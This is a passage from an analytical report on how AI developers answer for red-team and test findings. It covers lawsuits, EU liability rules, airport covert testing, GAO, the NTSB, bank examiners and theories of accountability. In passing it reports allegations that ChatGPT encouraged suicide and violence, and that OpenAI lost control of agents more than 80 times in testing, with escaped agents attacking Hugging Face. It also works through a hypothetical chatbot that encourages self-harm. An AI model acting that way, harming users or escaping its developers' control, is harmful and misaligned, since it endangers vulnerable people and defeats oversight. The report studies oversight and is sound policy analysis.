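Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. SAFE was the only one of the three bills with formal support from both parties, and only one Republican formally supported it. None of the bills would override stronger state laws. In June, by contrast, a draft of the broader Great American AI Act could have displaced all three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American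 AI Act* (2026).

### Questions from legislators

Legislators can question a developer without passing a new law. A congressional committee can hold a hearing, ask follow-up questions in public and subpoena documents that a company refuses to hand over. In early December 2026, members of both parties questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, about chips allegedly diverted to China through another company. Huang said he hadn't known about it. Hashim and colleagues reported that subpoenas for Nvidia's board looked likely, and they expected many more hearings once Democrats took control of Congress in January.

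That dispute was about exports, but a committee could question a developer about a test finding in the same way. It would be in a stronger position than Liam Byrne was when he asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report, because Congress can back a request with a subpoena. A subpoena could obtain evidence that an outside tester would never see and a published framework would never mention, such as an email in which a manager refused a fix.

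Hearings are also an unreliable way to examine technical evidence. The questioning of Huang was bitter, and a legislator who wants a memorable exchange may not ask which version of a model the red team tested. Committees have no testers and can't order a company to repair a model without a new law. They would get more from a developer by asking specific factual questions, such as on what date the red team reported the flaw, who read the report, and who approved the release.

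## Can people harmed by a known flaw obtain redress?

A hearing might establish who approved a release, and the developer might then repair the model, but neither would compensate the people the model had already harmed. If a shop's chatbot leaked a customer's card number and thieves emptied her account, she would still be missing the money.

The redress people need depends on the harm. Compensation pays for a loss. Correction changes a wrong decision or record, as when a bank approves a loan it had wrongly refused. With an explanation, people learn what happened to them and why, which they may need to know before they can claim anything else. An apology is an acknowledgment that somebody wronged them.

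*Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) describes people who obtained redress that involved no money. In 2021 a Dutch court required the ride-hailing company Ola to explain to its drivers how its automated system of penalties and deductions worked. In Finland, police had used Clearview AI's facial recognition software to look for victims of child sexual abuse, without proper privacy safeguards. The data protection ombudsman required that the victims be notified and told Clearview to erase their data. An acknowledgement can be harder to get. When an Instagram user described a troubling exchange with the chatbot of a US eating-disorder charity, one of the charity's vice-presidents accused the user of lying, and retracted the accusation only after other users objected.

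### Prevention before redress

Pi and Proctor argue that AI rules focus on preventing harm and neglect the people who are harmed anyway. Risk assessments, technical standards and red teaming are all meant to take place before any harm. Pi and Proctor want to keep these measures, but point out that even strict ones will miss some flaws. They are also wary of relying on incident reports, which help regulators see patterns but don't help the victim unless they lead to redress.

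The rules on redress have improved somewhat. The first draft of the EU's AI Act gave individuals no way to complain about a breach. The final version lets them complain to a market surveillance authority, and gives them a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems affect their rights, health or finances. Neither right includes compensation. The British government made redress one of its AI principles in 2023, but its 2024 guidance to regulators offered few standards or examples for putting it into practice.

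Pi and Proctor divide the search for redress into four steps: starting the process, choosing where to take the complaint, collecting evidence, and receiving and responding to a decision. People can fail at the first step because they don't know an AI system was involved. Pittsburgh used a predictive policing algorithm for 20 months before a university paper revealed it. People usually begin with the company's complaints department, but customers who accused the Apple Card of giving women lower credit limits reported that no appeal worked. An ombudsman is cheaper and faster than a court, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has proposed one for AI. The findings of a company's red team could help most with collecting evidence, but the victim doesn't have them.

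This analysis explains why a good claim might never reach anyone with the power to decide it. It relies on examples, so it can't show how often people fail to get redress.

### A lawsuit over a finding the developer already had

Suppose a developer's testers simulate 200 long conversations, each with more than 100 messages, between a new chatbot and a distressed user. The chatbot encourages self-harm in six of them (3%), but in none of 2,000 short conversations. The testers record this four weeks before release. Engineers add a filter that checks each message for dangerous content. They see no failures in 50 more long conversations, so the company releases the chatbot. Three months later, a man who has been talking to it for hours every night seriously injures himself after it encourages him to. He sues the developer in an American court. The law varies between states, but he generally has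 to prove a duty, a breach of it (or a defect in the product), causation and damage.

The injured user can't sue the chatbot, because it isn't a legal person, so he has to connect his injury to the company. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that US law imposes a duty of reasonable care on anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm, but that an AI system's independence can obscure what its developer could have foreseen. The company might argue that nobody could have predicted what the system would tell one user among millions. His best reply is the test record, which shows that the company's testers had already seen this kind of harm six times. The company only had to foresee the kind of harm, not his particular conversation.

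To show a breach, he would compare what the testers found with what the engineers did. The failures happened in long conversations, but the filter checked one message at a time. The second test was also too small. A chatbot that still failed in 3% of conversations would pass a test of 50 conversations about 22% of the time, so the clean result was weak evidence that the filter worked. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat a system's safety design as a proxy for how careful its makers were. A court that did so would ask why the filter didn't account for the length of a conversation.

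He could also claim that the chatbot was a defective product, and the argument would then focus more on the product's design than on the company's care. But American product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have struggled to apply it to software. When Pi and Proctor wrote in 2025, no product liability claim over software had succeeded in the United States.

Causation is probably the hardest part to prove. Because the man was distressed before he opened the chatbot, the developer's lawyers would search his medical history for signs that he would have hurt himself anyway. His chat logs might show that he had been calm until the chatbot encouraged him. The test record helps much less here, because it shows that the chatbot could encourage self-harm but not that encouragement leads people to act. If he had been harmed after a short conversation, the developer could also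 argue that its testers had found a different problem. Damage is easier to prove, since he has hospital bills and lost wages. People with a less tangible complaint, such as a higher risk of identity theft after a leak, may struggle to convince a court that they have suffered a concrete injury.

The developer would rely on the same test records. It could say that it went looking for a problem its competitors might not have tested for, found it in 3% of conversations designed to provoke it, built a safeguard and checked the result. Reasonable care doesn't mean perfection, so a jury might well accept this argument. Much would depend on the other documents from those four weeks. An email from a manager rejecting a limit on conversation length because it would delay the launch would badly damage the defence. Notes showing that the team had tried such a limit and dropped it because it cut off distressed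 users mid-conversation would help.

In American civil cases, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. This gives a claimant a power that most outside testers lack, but he has to file a plausible lawsuit first and pay experts to interpret the documents. Pi and Proctor note that negligence claims are expensive to investigate, especially when they involve software, and that the cost may deter people with good cases.

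### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and violence, fed delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI rushed from one model to the next with too little safety testing. Iowa also brought a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states say the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people into believing ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety.

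A claim of deception avoids some of the injured man's difficulties. The states rely mainly on consumer protection law, which covers what a company told its customers. If OpenAI assured parents that ChatGPT was safe while its own tests suggested otherwise, the contrast could be strong evidence even if nobody could prove that a given test would have prevented a particular injury.

Of the remedies Arkansas is seeking from OpenAI, only the money for users is clearly redress. Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, reported that the state wants a penalty of $10,000 for every violation, doubled where the victim was older or had a disability, along with damages and money back for users. The state also wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work.

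OpenAI responded that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said that outside experts review its policies and its model's behaviour, and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Its listed safeguards included parental controls and reminders to take a break (Xinhua, 2026, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*). Fortune noted that all the states' allegations might predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states doubted that the new version was any less dangerous. Even if it is much safer, that would not answer a claim by someone the old version had harmed.

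Florida had sued in June, and its suit includes more about testing. In the *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General asks the court to hold Sam Altman personally liable and calls ChatGPT a public nuisance. The suit also treats ChatGPT as a defective product, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. As quoted in Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, Florida alleges that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for only one week and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. It also alleges that the team that assessed catastrophic risks later called the process "squeezed".

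Private claimants have made similar allegations. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT kept discussing suicide with him despite his obvious distress, and that OpenAI shortened GPT-4o's safety testing to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied in court that ChatGPT had caused his death and said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The plaintiffs in two federal lawsuits filed in July 2026 over a shooting at Florida State University allege that OpenAI reduced its safety testing in the months before the attack.

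An injury claim is harder to win by alleging rushed testing than by showing that managers ignored a test finding. The injured man in the worked example can point to six recorded failures. Someone who complains that a test lasted one week has to argue that a longer test would have found the flaw, that OpenAI would then have acted on it, and that this would have prevented the injury. OpenAI can dispute each of these points, although internal documents might support some of them.

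No court has found any of these allegations to be true. By mid-October, the California courts had combined many of the earlier private suits into one coordinated proceeding, and Bernard and Hendrix reported that lawyers expected four new suits to join it. In September, Florida asked its court to halt ChatGPT's development while the case ran. More states have sued since those eight. Texas sued on October 23 and wants a court-appointed expert to approve OpenAI's new models (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). California followed in November. The cases could end without a ruling on whether OpenAI tested enough. In August, Meta settled child-safety claims by nearly every state for $18 billion and agreed to change its platforms.

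### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU has tried to make such claims easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which governments approved in October 2024, treats software as a product and imposes strict liability, so claimants don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. They still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive helps with the evidence. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law. It covers only products placed on the market after that date, so earlier products remain under the old rules.

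If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that its product was defective. Suppose the man with the chatbot lived in Germany and the developer refused to hand over its tests of long conversations. The court would presume a defect, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. According to Pi and Proctor, courts applying the directive also presume a defect when the product broke safety requirements set by law or when an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

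The directive generally excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer whose own testers had found the defect could hardly use that defence.

Critics whom Pi and Proctor cite still call the directive a half-measure, and courts will have to decide how much a developer can withhold from a victim to protect its secrets. The man's medical history would also still be a problem for his claim, because presuming that the chatbot was defective doesn't settle whether it caused his injury.

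### Why a developer might prefer not to know

If test records can help people sue, a developer may choose to produce fewer of them. Imagine a flaw that will cause $10 million of harm unless the developer spends $2 million on finding and fixing it. Under a rule that requires proof of carelessness, suppose victims have a 60% chance of winning if a test record shows the developer knew about the flaw, but only a 10% chance if it never looked. Not looking then costs the developer an expected $1 million, which is less than finding and fixing the flaw. Under strict liability, victims might have a 60% chance of winning whether or not the developer had tested. Not looking would then cost an expected $6 million, so finding and fixing the flaw would be cheaper.

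These numbers are invented, and real negligence law excuses ignorance less than the example suggests. A court can ask what a careful developer would have discovered, so a company that never tested long conversations might lose for that reason alone. But a claimant would need experts to explain what a reasonable test programme looks like, and AI testing has few settled standards. A dated internal warning is much easier for a jury to understand than that testimony.

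A company can also test properly but try to keep the results out of court. It might have its lawyers hire the red team and claim legal privilege, which in the United States protects confidential requests to a lawyer for advice and the advice itself, but not the underlying facts. A separate protection covers documents prepared for litigation. Companies have tried this after data breaches, but in 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on its breach because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons. A developer that red-teams every model before release would face the same objection. Lawyers can still influence what people write down, for example by asking testers to report bad news by telephone.

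It is hard to know how much of this happens at AI companies, because a test that nobody ran leaves no record. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas about escaped AI agents with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. This is a related problem, but it concerns records that OpenAI allegedly withheld, not ones it avoided creating. It is also one side's account, and companies often have legitimate disputes with investigators over what a subpoena covers. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors a month after the eight states sued, which is some evidence that lawsuits don't stop developers from allowing scrutiny.

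The law could make testing and record-keeping compulsory, as the EU does for the most capable models. A missing record then becomes evidence against the developer. Another option is strict liability. The SAFE AI Act draft in Congress would move towards it by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. American courts already take a milder approach to repairs. They generally don't let a claimant use a later fix as proof of earlier negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to fix flaws.

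Extending that protection to test results would encourage candid testing, but it would take away the injured man's best evidence. A better compromise might be to let him use the results while telling the jury to give the company credit for looking for flaws. Knowing about a flaw would then hurt the company mainly when it had done too little about it. Some temptation to test less would remain, because a company that expects to ignore its findings would still prefer not to have any.

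### When no single victim can sue

Some harms cannot be detected from a single case. Pi and Proctor describe iTutorGroup, a company whose hiring software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. Each applicant saw only their own rejection, and it could have had many explanations. The pattern was clear only to someone who could see the rejections together. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued the company.

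Statistics can prove that a product harmed a group without proving that it harmed any particular person. Suppose that 200 of a chatbot's distressed users would have injured themselves this year anyway, and a flaw in the chatbot raises the number to 300. The flaw caused 100 injuries, but without further evidence, the chance that it caused any one person's injury is only a third. Civil courts normally require more than half, so all 300 users could sue and lose. Chat logs might help some of them prove their claims, but a regulator that can act on the total is in a much better position than any of the victims.

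If a flawed shopping assistant overcharges a million people by $5 each, the company gains $5 million, but no customer has lost enough to justify hiring a lawyer. Group lawsuits exist partly to solve this problem. An EU directive from 2020 lets approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers, and in the United States the Federal Trade Commission can sue a company and share the proceeds among the people it injured.

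Other harms fall on the public at large. California sued OpenAI over the agents that attacked Hugging Face, using the legal theory named in the headline of Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance law lets a government act against conduct that endangers the community without waiting for each person to prove a loss. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. It also says OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. In October, OpenAI had said that its own review found nothing close to the July attack.

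California argues that people who rely on connected computers shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' experiments. It is asking for court orders, civil penalties and an end to the danger. If it wins, OpenAI may have to test its models more safely, but a business that paid to repair its systems after an attack would have to bring its own claim to recover the money.

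## What have other public oversight systems done with test findings?

Governments have decades of experience trying to get flaws fixed before anyone is hurt, whereas most lawsuits begin afterward. The closest parallel to AI red teaming is in airport security, where undercover inspectors try to get fake bombs past bag screeners.

### The airport red team before 2001

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a red team after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988. The team had four to eight members at a time and reported to FAA headquarters. Airlines were responsible for screening at the time and generally left it to contractors.

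In 1996 the team planned 60 tests of how US airlines X-rayed checked bags at Frankfurt airport. Screeners missed the fake bomb in all of the first 13. The FAA paused the tests to give the airlines a chance to improve, but when the team resumed a few months later, screeners missed it in all 18 further tests. The FAA then ended the project.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, team member Bogdan Dzakovic filed a complaint alleging that managers had suppressed the team's results to protect the airlines. In *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic* (2003), he told the commission investigating the attacks that the team had breached security up to 90% of the time. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002) investigated his complaint and found no evidence of a cover-up. But it confirmed that the team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence, and that many of the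 weaknesses remained immediately after September 11.

The inspector general blamed poor follow-up rather than a cover-up. The team wrote a report after every trip, and headquarters sent summaries to the field offices that supervised airports from day to day. Headquarters also sent airlines letters demanding corrections, but the field offices usually saw neither the letters nor the replies. Nobody at headquarters tracked whether the airlines had fixed the problems.

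The testers heard little either. According to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles complaints from federal whistleblowers, FAA staff had responded to the Frankfurt results by training screeners with X-ray images of the bags they had missed and by persuading German officials to add layers of security. The red team didn't know this, and some members concluded that management had done nothing.

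The FAA could fine airlines, but it considered the red team's findings unsuitable as evidence. Inspectors from the field offices used a standard test that the screening contractors knew about, with the fake bomb easy to see in an uncluttered bag. The red team hid it among other objects, as a terrorist would. The FAA's position was reasonable, because it is hard to justify fining a company for failing a test that goes beyond the published criteria. But it meant the most realistic tests had the least legal force. AI red teams could easily run into the same difficulty, since they are supposed to try attacks that nobody has written into a rule.

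The Special Counsel concluded that the FAA had "grossly mismanaged" the programme, and asked what had happened to the people responsible. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which had taken over airport screening, replied without identifying any responsible managers. It said instead that it had excluded every former red team member from its new covert testing programme, although the inspector general had not accused the testers of anything.

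### Covert tests at the TSA

In February 2003 the TSA told the Special Counsel that it had created a system for tracking its testers' recommendations. Five years later, GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008) found that neither the testers nor the office in charge of screening had a systematic way of tracking them. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

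TSA testers carried out more than 20,000 covert tests between September 2002 and June 2007, and made 43 recommendations to the screening office. The office acted on 25 of them (58%). For the other 18, it either did nothing or took action that wasn't clearly connected to the problem. It didn't systematically record why it rejected recommendations, and nobody ran follow-up tests to see whether the changes worked, so the share of weaknesses the TSA fixed could be lower than 58%.

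Some of the inaction may have been justified. GAO accepted that not every recommendation was feasible and that the TSA had to consider cost and passengers' convenience. Failed tests also don't always indicate a serious problem. TSA officials said they didn't want airports to pass every test, since that would suggest the tests were too easy.

A set of tests in 2015 had much faster consequences. Investigators for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, got fake weapons and explosives through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Joint Thune and Nelson Statement on TSA Checkpoint Test Failure*. The department would not confirm the reported failure rate (GBH, *Head of TSA Reassigned After Tests Reveal Security Failures*, 2015). Within 24 hours of seeing the preliminary results, the secretary of homeland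 security called in the TSA's leaders and ordered a plan to correct the problems (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2015). He later reassigned the TSA's acting head and ordered new procedures, retraining and fresh tests of the equipment (Associated Press, *Homeland to revise airport screening; TSA head reassigned*, 2015).

The TSA already knew about the problem. Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reported that the agency's internal tests had produced similar results. The inspector general could take the finding to someone above the agency who could replace its head, which probably explains much of the difference. But pressure from above didn't solve the problem permanently. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2019) told Congress that it had found vulnerabilities in all four covert tests it had conducted since 2014.

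In 2015 the TSA also set up a formal process for resolving weaknesses that affected the whole agency. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) examined nine weaknesses that the testers had submitted, three of them directly related to screening passengers and bags. By September 2018 the TSA had closed one, after two years, because the responsible office had changed its policies. The other eight had been open for four months to two and a half years. The TSA had taken four, five and seven months to put an office in charge of three of them.

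The TSA said that some weaknesses were complicated to fix and that it used temporary measures in the meantime. But the process had no deadlines and no procedure for stalled cases. For two of the weaknesses, changes in leadership or staff contributed to delays of more than two years.

GAO made nine recommendations, and the TSA implemented all of them. Under the TSA's revised rules, a committee has 60 days to assign each weakness to an office and set out a plan. TSA officials review progress every quarter and refer missed milestones to a group that includes the agency's head. This shows that the TSA could respond fully when an outside body publicly tracked its progress. But rewriting a procedure is much easier than closing a gap in airport security, so the result doesn't show that GAO was far more persuasive than the testers.

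### Recommendations without the power to enforce them

GAO can't order an agency to do anything. It publishes each recommendation with its status and wants evidence of a fix before closing one. One such list, GAO's *Transportation Security Administration*, includes a recommendation about screeners' dissatisfaction with their work-life balance. In 2024 the TSA reported that a new labour agreement would help, but the agreement ended in March 2025 and GAO left the recommendation open.

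Federal law gives an agency 180 days to tell Congress what it has done about recommendations from the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The agency must also report to the committees that control its budget. By GAO's count, agencies have usually implemented between 70% and 80% of its recommendations within four years.

Congress supplies much of the pressure behind these figures. At a 2019 U.S. House hearing on the TSA, the chair said that a bipartisan group of members had asked GAO for the review of covert testing in 2016, and demanded to know why warnings had been "languishing for years". An agency that ignores GAO may have to explain itself to the legislators who set its budget. AI developers don't get their budgets from Congress, so a public list of their unfixed flaws would put less pressure on them unless customers, investors or regulators used it.

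The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents such as plane crashes and train collisions, also cannot compel a fix. When it sends a recommendation to the secretary of transportation, the secretary has 90 days to reply in writing. The secretary must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and give reasons for any refusal. The board then publicly classifies the response as acceptable or unacceptable. The board reports that, over the long run, recipients have accepted more than 80% of its recommendations.

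That figure doesn't measure how much safer transport became, and a board could raise it by recommending only easy changes. The legal duty to reply applies to the department but not to the airlines and manufacturers that receive recommendations. Private companies often reply anyway, but an AI developer would have no legal duty to do so unless Congress passed a new law.

A reply is also not always enough to get a recommendation carried out. For decades the NTSB urged railways to install systems that automatically stop a train when its driver misses a signal. Congress required them in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways didn't finish installing them until 2020.

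Agencies can also miss deadlines for responding to findings. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that the TSA had still not given a required response to one covert-testing audit nearly five months after the audit's release, so auditors couldn't tell whether the agency agreed with the findings. Officials had classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited access to 13 people. Secrecy may have been necessary to keep the weakness from attackers, but the people who have to fix a flaw need access to the finding that describes it.

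### Examiners with enforcement powers

Bank examiners have the powers that GAO and the NTSB lack. A dedicated team of government examiners monitors each of the largest US banks all year. The examiners have a legal right to see the bank's records and can question its staff. When they find a serious weakness, they can require the bank to submit a plan for correcting it, and they keep the finding open until they have checked the correction. If the bank doesn't cooperate, its regulator can issue binding orders, impose fines or remove executives.

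A regulator can also make a bank's growth depend on fixing the problem. In 2018, after a scandal over accounts that customers had never requested, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its existing size. It lifted the limit in 2025, after concluding that the bank had improved its governance and risk controls. Unlike a one-time fine, the limit cost the bank money for as long as the problems lasted.

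Bank examiners don't always use their powers in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Most such findings are confidential, which helps prevent panics. In this case, confidentiality meant that depositors and legislators couldn't ask why so many findings were unresolved.

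| System | Duty to reply | Check on the correction | If the recipient does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA red team | Airlines answered letters from headquarters | Headquarters did not track corrections | Fines possible, but not on the red team's evidence |
| TSA testers, as GAO found them in 2008 | None that anyone tracked | No follow-up tests | Often no recorded explanation |
| GAO | Agency reports to Congress within 180 days | GAO reviews evidence before closing | Public listing, hearings, questions about the budget |
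| NTSB | Transportation secretary replies within 90 days | Board judges the response | Public "unacceptable" rating; Congress may legislate |
| Bank examiners | Bank submits a plan | Examiners verify it | Orders, fines, limits on growth |

Embedded AI evaluators most resemble bank examiners, but they have a weaker legal position than even the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB can subpoena evidence and is entitled to a reply to its recommendations from the Department of Transportation, while an evaluator has only the rights in its contract.

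### Independent verification organisations

The Belfer Center researchers who found no documented mitigation for most significant AI findings also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that developers might respond more consistently if AI had formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. Airport testing supports this. The testers had the access they needed, but for years their agencies had no reliable way to respond to their findings or check the corrections. But comparing industries can't show how much difference these mechanisms would make in AI, because the other industries also have regulators with legal powers.

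*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed proposal for independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that would check whether AI systems meet set criteria. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in the growth of such work, but their plan deals with several of the failures at the FAA and the TSA.

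Suppose such an organisation finds that a shop's chatbot leaks card numbers in 2% of conversations about refunds. Under the proposal, the case would go roughly like this:

1. The organisation describes the flaw and says what evidence would show that the company has corrected it. It might ask for 150 refund conversations without a leak, which is just enough to rule out a 2% failure rate with 95% confidence.
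2. The company takes corrective action or disputes the finding. Either way, it sends its reasons to the organisation and to the body that licenses it.
3. The organisation retests the chatbot. It also checks that the correction hasn't broken anything else, such as the ability to process a refund.
4. If the company still disagrees, a panel of other qualified evaluators examines the technical dispute.
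5. Anything unresolved stays visible in the assessment record. Where corrective action is needed, the relevant regulator or court can see the full report.

Kalkar and colleagues want the company to have a "defined opportunity to respond". The rules should set this as a number of days, because the TSA's process drifted without a deadline. The procedure also depends on a regulator or court that can act when the company refuses to make a correction, because the verification organisation supplies the evidence but can't force the shop to disconnect its payment database.

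The proposal is also meant to stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want AI companies to pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the evaluator. Part of the fund would be reserved for work, such as retesting, that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. The licensing body would inspect a sample of evaluations, much as a US oversight board inspects the work of financial auditors.

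If a company refuses to hand over information, an arbitrator could make a binding decision. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't get a clean result by withholding documents.

Some states have begun to create parts of this system. In September 2026 California passed SB 813, which sets up a process to designate verification organisations but doesn't require any developer to use one. Connecticut has approved a pilot with up to five organisations. Companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This gives them a reason to take part, but it could make it harder for injured people to sue if the checks are weak.

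### Where the comparisons fail

AI has few settled standards for a regulator to enforce. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, acknowledged that assessments can be inconsistent because technical standards are lacking, and that few outside organisations can do them rigorously. Britain's AI Security Institute has said the science is too immature for a test to certify that a system is safe. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked specifications for high-quality security red-teaming as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security, although three of the paper's authors work for a company that sells red-teaming.

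Regulators in older industries can ask whether a test measures what it is supposed to. US nuclear regulators, as Kalkar and colleagues note, want computer models of reactor accidents compared with experimental data. AI evaluators often have no such data, because nobody can run an experiment to learn how many novices would build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help.

This is a good reason to be careful about fines for failing a test, but a weaker reason to let developers ignore the results. The transportation secretary must respond to the NTSB's recommendations even when no existing rule covers the problem. A law could similarly require AI developers to respond to a serious finding within 90 days, without first settling how safe a model must be.

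Models also change much faster than airports or banks. One of the TSA's weaknesses had been open for 30 months, and an AI developer might replace a tested model several times in that period. Kalkar and colleagues say a finding should apply only to the version and setting tested, and that an updated model needs a new review. This prevents a company from advertising an earlier version's passing result for a new model, but it could also let the company dismiss an old failure by saying that the model no longer exists. A tracking system would need to keep the flaw open until somebody had tested the replacement for it. Speed can also help with fixing flaws, since a developer can change a model for all its users in a day, while the TSA has to retrain staff at hundreds of airports.

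The developer may be the only party able to test an AI model, and this difference from other oversight systems is the hardest to overcome. An outsider needs the developer's permission to try an unreleased model, whereas an airport inspector can test security by joining the queue with a packed bag. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that 68% of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards were internal. Some of the outside evaluators also received funding from the developers they helped to assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that even the best third-party assessments of AI lacked standard features of audits in older industries.

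Bank examiners face a milder version of this problem, because they can't recreate every calculation a large bank makes. They inspect the bank's own tests and ask for more when the results look doubtful. AI evaluators could do the same by choosing the test cases, watching the developer's staff run them and keeping a copy of the results. They would still depend on the developer to give them the right model and tell them about tests it had already run.

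## Does finding flaws without an enforceable remedy count as accountability?

The Government Accountability Office can't force an agency to fix anything, but agencies carry out most of its recommendations, and few people would deny that it holds them to account. An outsider who reports a flaw to an AI developer can't force a fix either, and the developer may never reply. Whether the outsider also holds the developer to account depends on which parts of an accountability relationship are essential.

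Fixing a flaw isn't in itself a form of accountability, since a company could fix a leak in its shop chatbot overnight without explaining itself to anyone. Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires a penalty, or at least the threat of one.

### Are sanctions essential?

Bovens agrees with two other scholars of government, Richard Mulgan and Kaare Strom, who include the possibility of sanctions in the definition of accountability. Nobody has to impose a sanction. A minister who satisfies parliament suffers no penalty, but knows that a bad answer could end their career. Bovens thinks that without that possibility, the minister is only passing on information.

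Bovens's looser word "consequences" can include a forum vetoing a decision or rewarding good conduct. Even having to explain oneself in front of television cameras can count. He gives the example of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner whose public image and career were ruined amid publicity about alleged nepotism.

Other scholars think, with good reason, that reporting, justifying and debating are enough for accountability. A manager who expects to explain a launch to a well-informed critic will think harder about it beforehand, and may discover that she has no good explanation. The critic's questions may also reveal facts that a fine would not.

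People who can't be punished may have little reason to answer their critics. *Mapping accountability* (Lindberg, 2013) raises this problem with "societal accountability", in which campaigners and journalists press officials for explanations but have no right to punish them. Officials then disclose only as much as they like, so in effect they hold themselves to account.

The political scientist Andreas Schedler took a position in between. He divided accountability into answerability, the duty to inform and explain, and enforcement, the capacity to punish. He treated information, justification and punishment as matters of degree, and thought that an arrangement could lack one of them and still count as accountability. This view is convenient for describing AI testing, which often produces plenty of information and very little punishment. But it makes it hard to say when an arrangement stops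 being accountability. Lindberg asks why two or three conditions can't be missing if one can.

Lindberg has five conditions of his own for accountability. Somebody must account for a definite area of responsibility to somebody else, who has a right to demand information and justification. The fifth is a right to punish a failure to provide them, which covers refusing to explain a decision but not making a bad one. A right to punish the decision too would make the arrangement stronger, but Lindberg doesn't consider it essential.

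### The ombudsman as a test case

Ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public bodies, usually can't impose penalties. Bovens still counts them as accountability forums because other people act on their reports. Lindberg also counts them, but because they can typically go to court when an office withholds information or refuses to justify itself.

Suppose an ombudsman for AI investigates the chatbot and asks why the product manager left it connected to the payment database. If the company refuses to answer, a court can fine it. If the company replies that the fix would have delayed the launch, the ombudsman can publish the reply and call it a poor reason, but can't order the company to do anything. The company is already accountable by Lindberg's definition, but by Bovens's it also matters whether anyone who reads the ombudsman's report, such as a regulator or a customer, might act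 on it.

An arrangement can also meet Bovens's definition but fail Lindberg's. OpenAI can refuse requests for more records from Transluce, one of its invited assessors. Transluce can report the refusal publicly, which would embarrass OpenAI and might satisfy Bovens's definition. But the published terms include no penalty for refusing, so the arrangement fails Lindberg's fifth condition. Lindberg's definition is more lenient than Bovens's about bad conduct but stricter about failure to respond. That strictness is useful for AI testing because developers have publicly documented a response to only a small share of the serious findings that outsiders publish.

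### Rival meanings of the word

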